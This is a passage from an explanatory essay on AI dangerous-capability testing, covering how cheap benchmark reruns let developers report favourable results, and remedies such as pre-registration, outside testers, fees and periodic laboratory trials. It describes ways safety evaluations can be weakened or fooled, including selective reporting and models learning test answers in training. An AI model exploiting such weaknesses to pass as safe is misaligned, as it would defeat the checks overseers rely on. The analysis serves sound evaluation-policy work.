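AI tests provide hardly any deterrence of this kind. A benchmark can cost as much to build as the laboratory trial did, but it costs very little to rerun. Suppose a run costs $1,000 and releasing the model is worth $100 million. By Tetenov's formula, the test would deter the developer of a dangerous model only if the model had less than a one in 100,000 chance of passing as safe.

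The developer usually runs the test itself, so it can choose which result to report. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of looking safe each time, 14 independent runs give the developer a better than even chance of at least one reassuring result. Reruns of the same questions would not be fully independent, but the developer could also change the prompts, the tools or the scoring between runs. Even an honest team can end up selecting results this way if it expects its model to be safe and looks for bugs only after alarming scores.

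Timing also weakens the deterrent. A drug company can abandon a weak drug before it pays for the most expensive trials, but an AI developer has already spent most of the money by the time it tests a finished model, and often only then learns what the model can do. A strict threshold could still lead the developer to plan its next model differently, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

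### Registration, outside testers and harder tests

Registration would make reruns visible. Before testing, a developer would file a plan listing the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the scoring method, and the score that would count as crossing the threshold. It would then report every run. The developer could still change its plan, but readers would know. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one of their tasks after the trial had ended. Because they disclosed the change and made it before they learned who had used AI, the change does little to weaken their result.

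Developers could also register what they would do about each possible result, so that nobody could decide afterwards that 5% was too low to matter. METR's account recommends that researchers register predictions too, because the forecasts for the laboratory trial showed how surprising its result was. None of this would make the test tasks more realistic or draw out abilities that the tester had overlooked. Publishing full details of the tasks in advance could make the test worse if the model learned the answers in training, so some of the filing would have to stay sealed until after the test.

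Outside testers would have less reason than the developer to prefer a reassuring result, and they might find abilities the developer had missed. If a second team's test is as good as the first and its errors are independent, averaging the two scores raises d′ from 1.5 to about 2.1. In the example of 100 models, a developer could keep false alarms at 14 and cut missed dangers from three to about one. Averaging would help much less if both teams used the same questions and the same weak tools. Outsiders also need an unfiltered version of the model and enough time to learn how to use it well. If they have only a few days with the public version, they may understate the model's abilities more than the developer does.

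Charging the developer for an outside trial would restore some of the deterrent. If a developer paid $1.9 million for each attempt to clear a model worth $100 million, the false-clearance rate could be as high as 1.9% under Tetenov's formula, about the level drug regulators use. But the fee would deter only a developer that suspected its model was dangerous, and a small company with a safe model might not be able to afford it.

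Harder tests would give other companies and governments a better reason to act on an alarm, but developers would still need the easy ones to clear weak models quickly. Suppose a developer gave both tests in the table to 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and every model that passed the hard test also passed the easy one. About 36 models would fail the easy test, and almost certainly none of them would be dangerous. About seven would pass the hard test, six of them dangerous and one a false alarm. The other 57 would pass only the easy test, and about four of them would be dangerous, so the two tests would leave more than half of the models in doubt.

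Regular laboratory trials could help with the models in between. METR proposes running them about twice a year, with quick benchmarks for each new model in the meantime, and suggests that a continuous trial could recruit new participants as models come out. Once a trial has its participants and laboratory, adding another model costs little. Trials of whether AI helps experts, who may be more dangerous than beginners, would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

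A developer that released a model between trials would accept some risk for a few months. According to METR's account, that risk is tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards when the results arrive. If people have already downloaded the model, the results would arrive too late for the developer to tighten safeguards on those copies.
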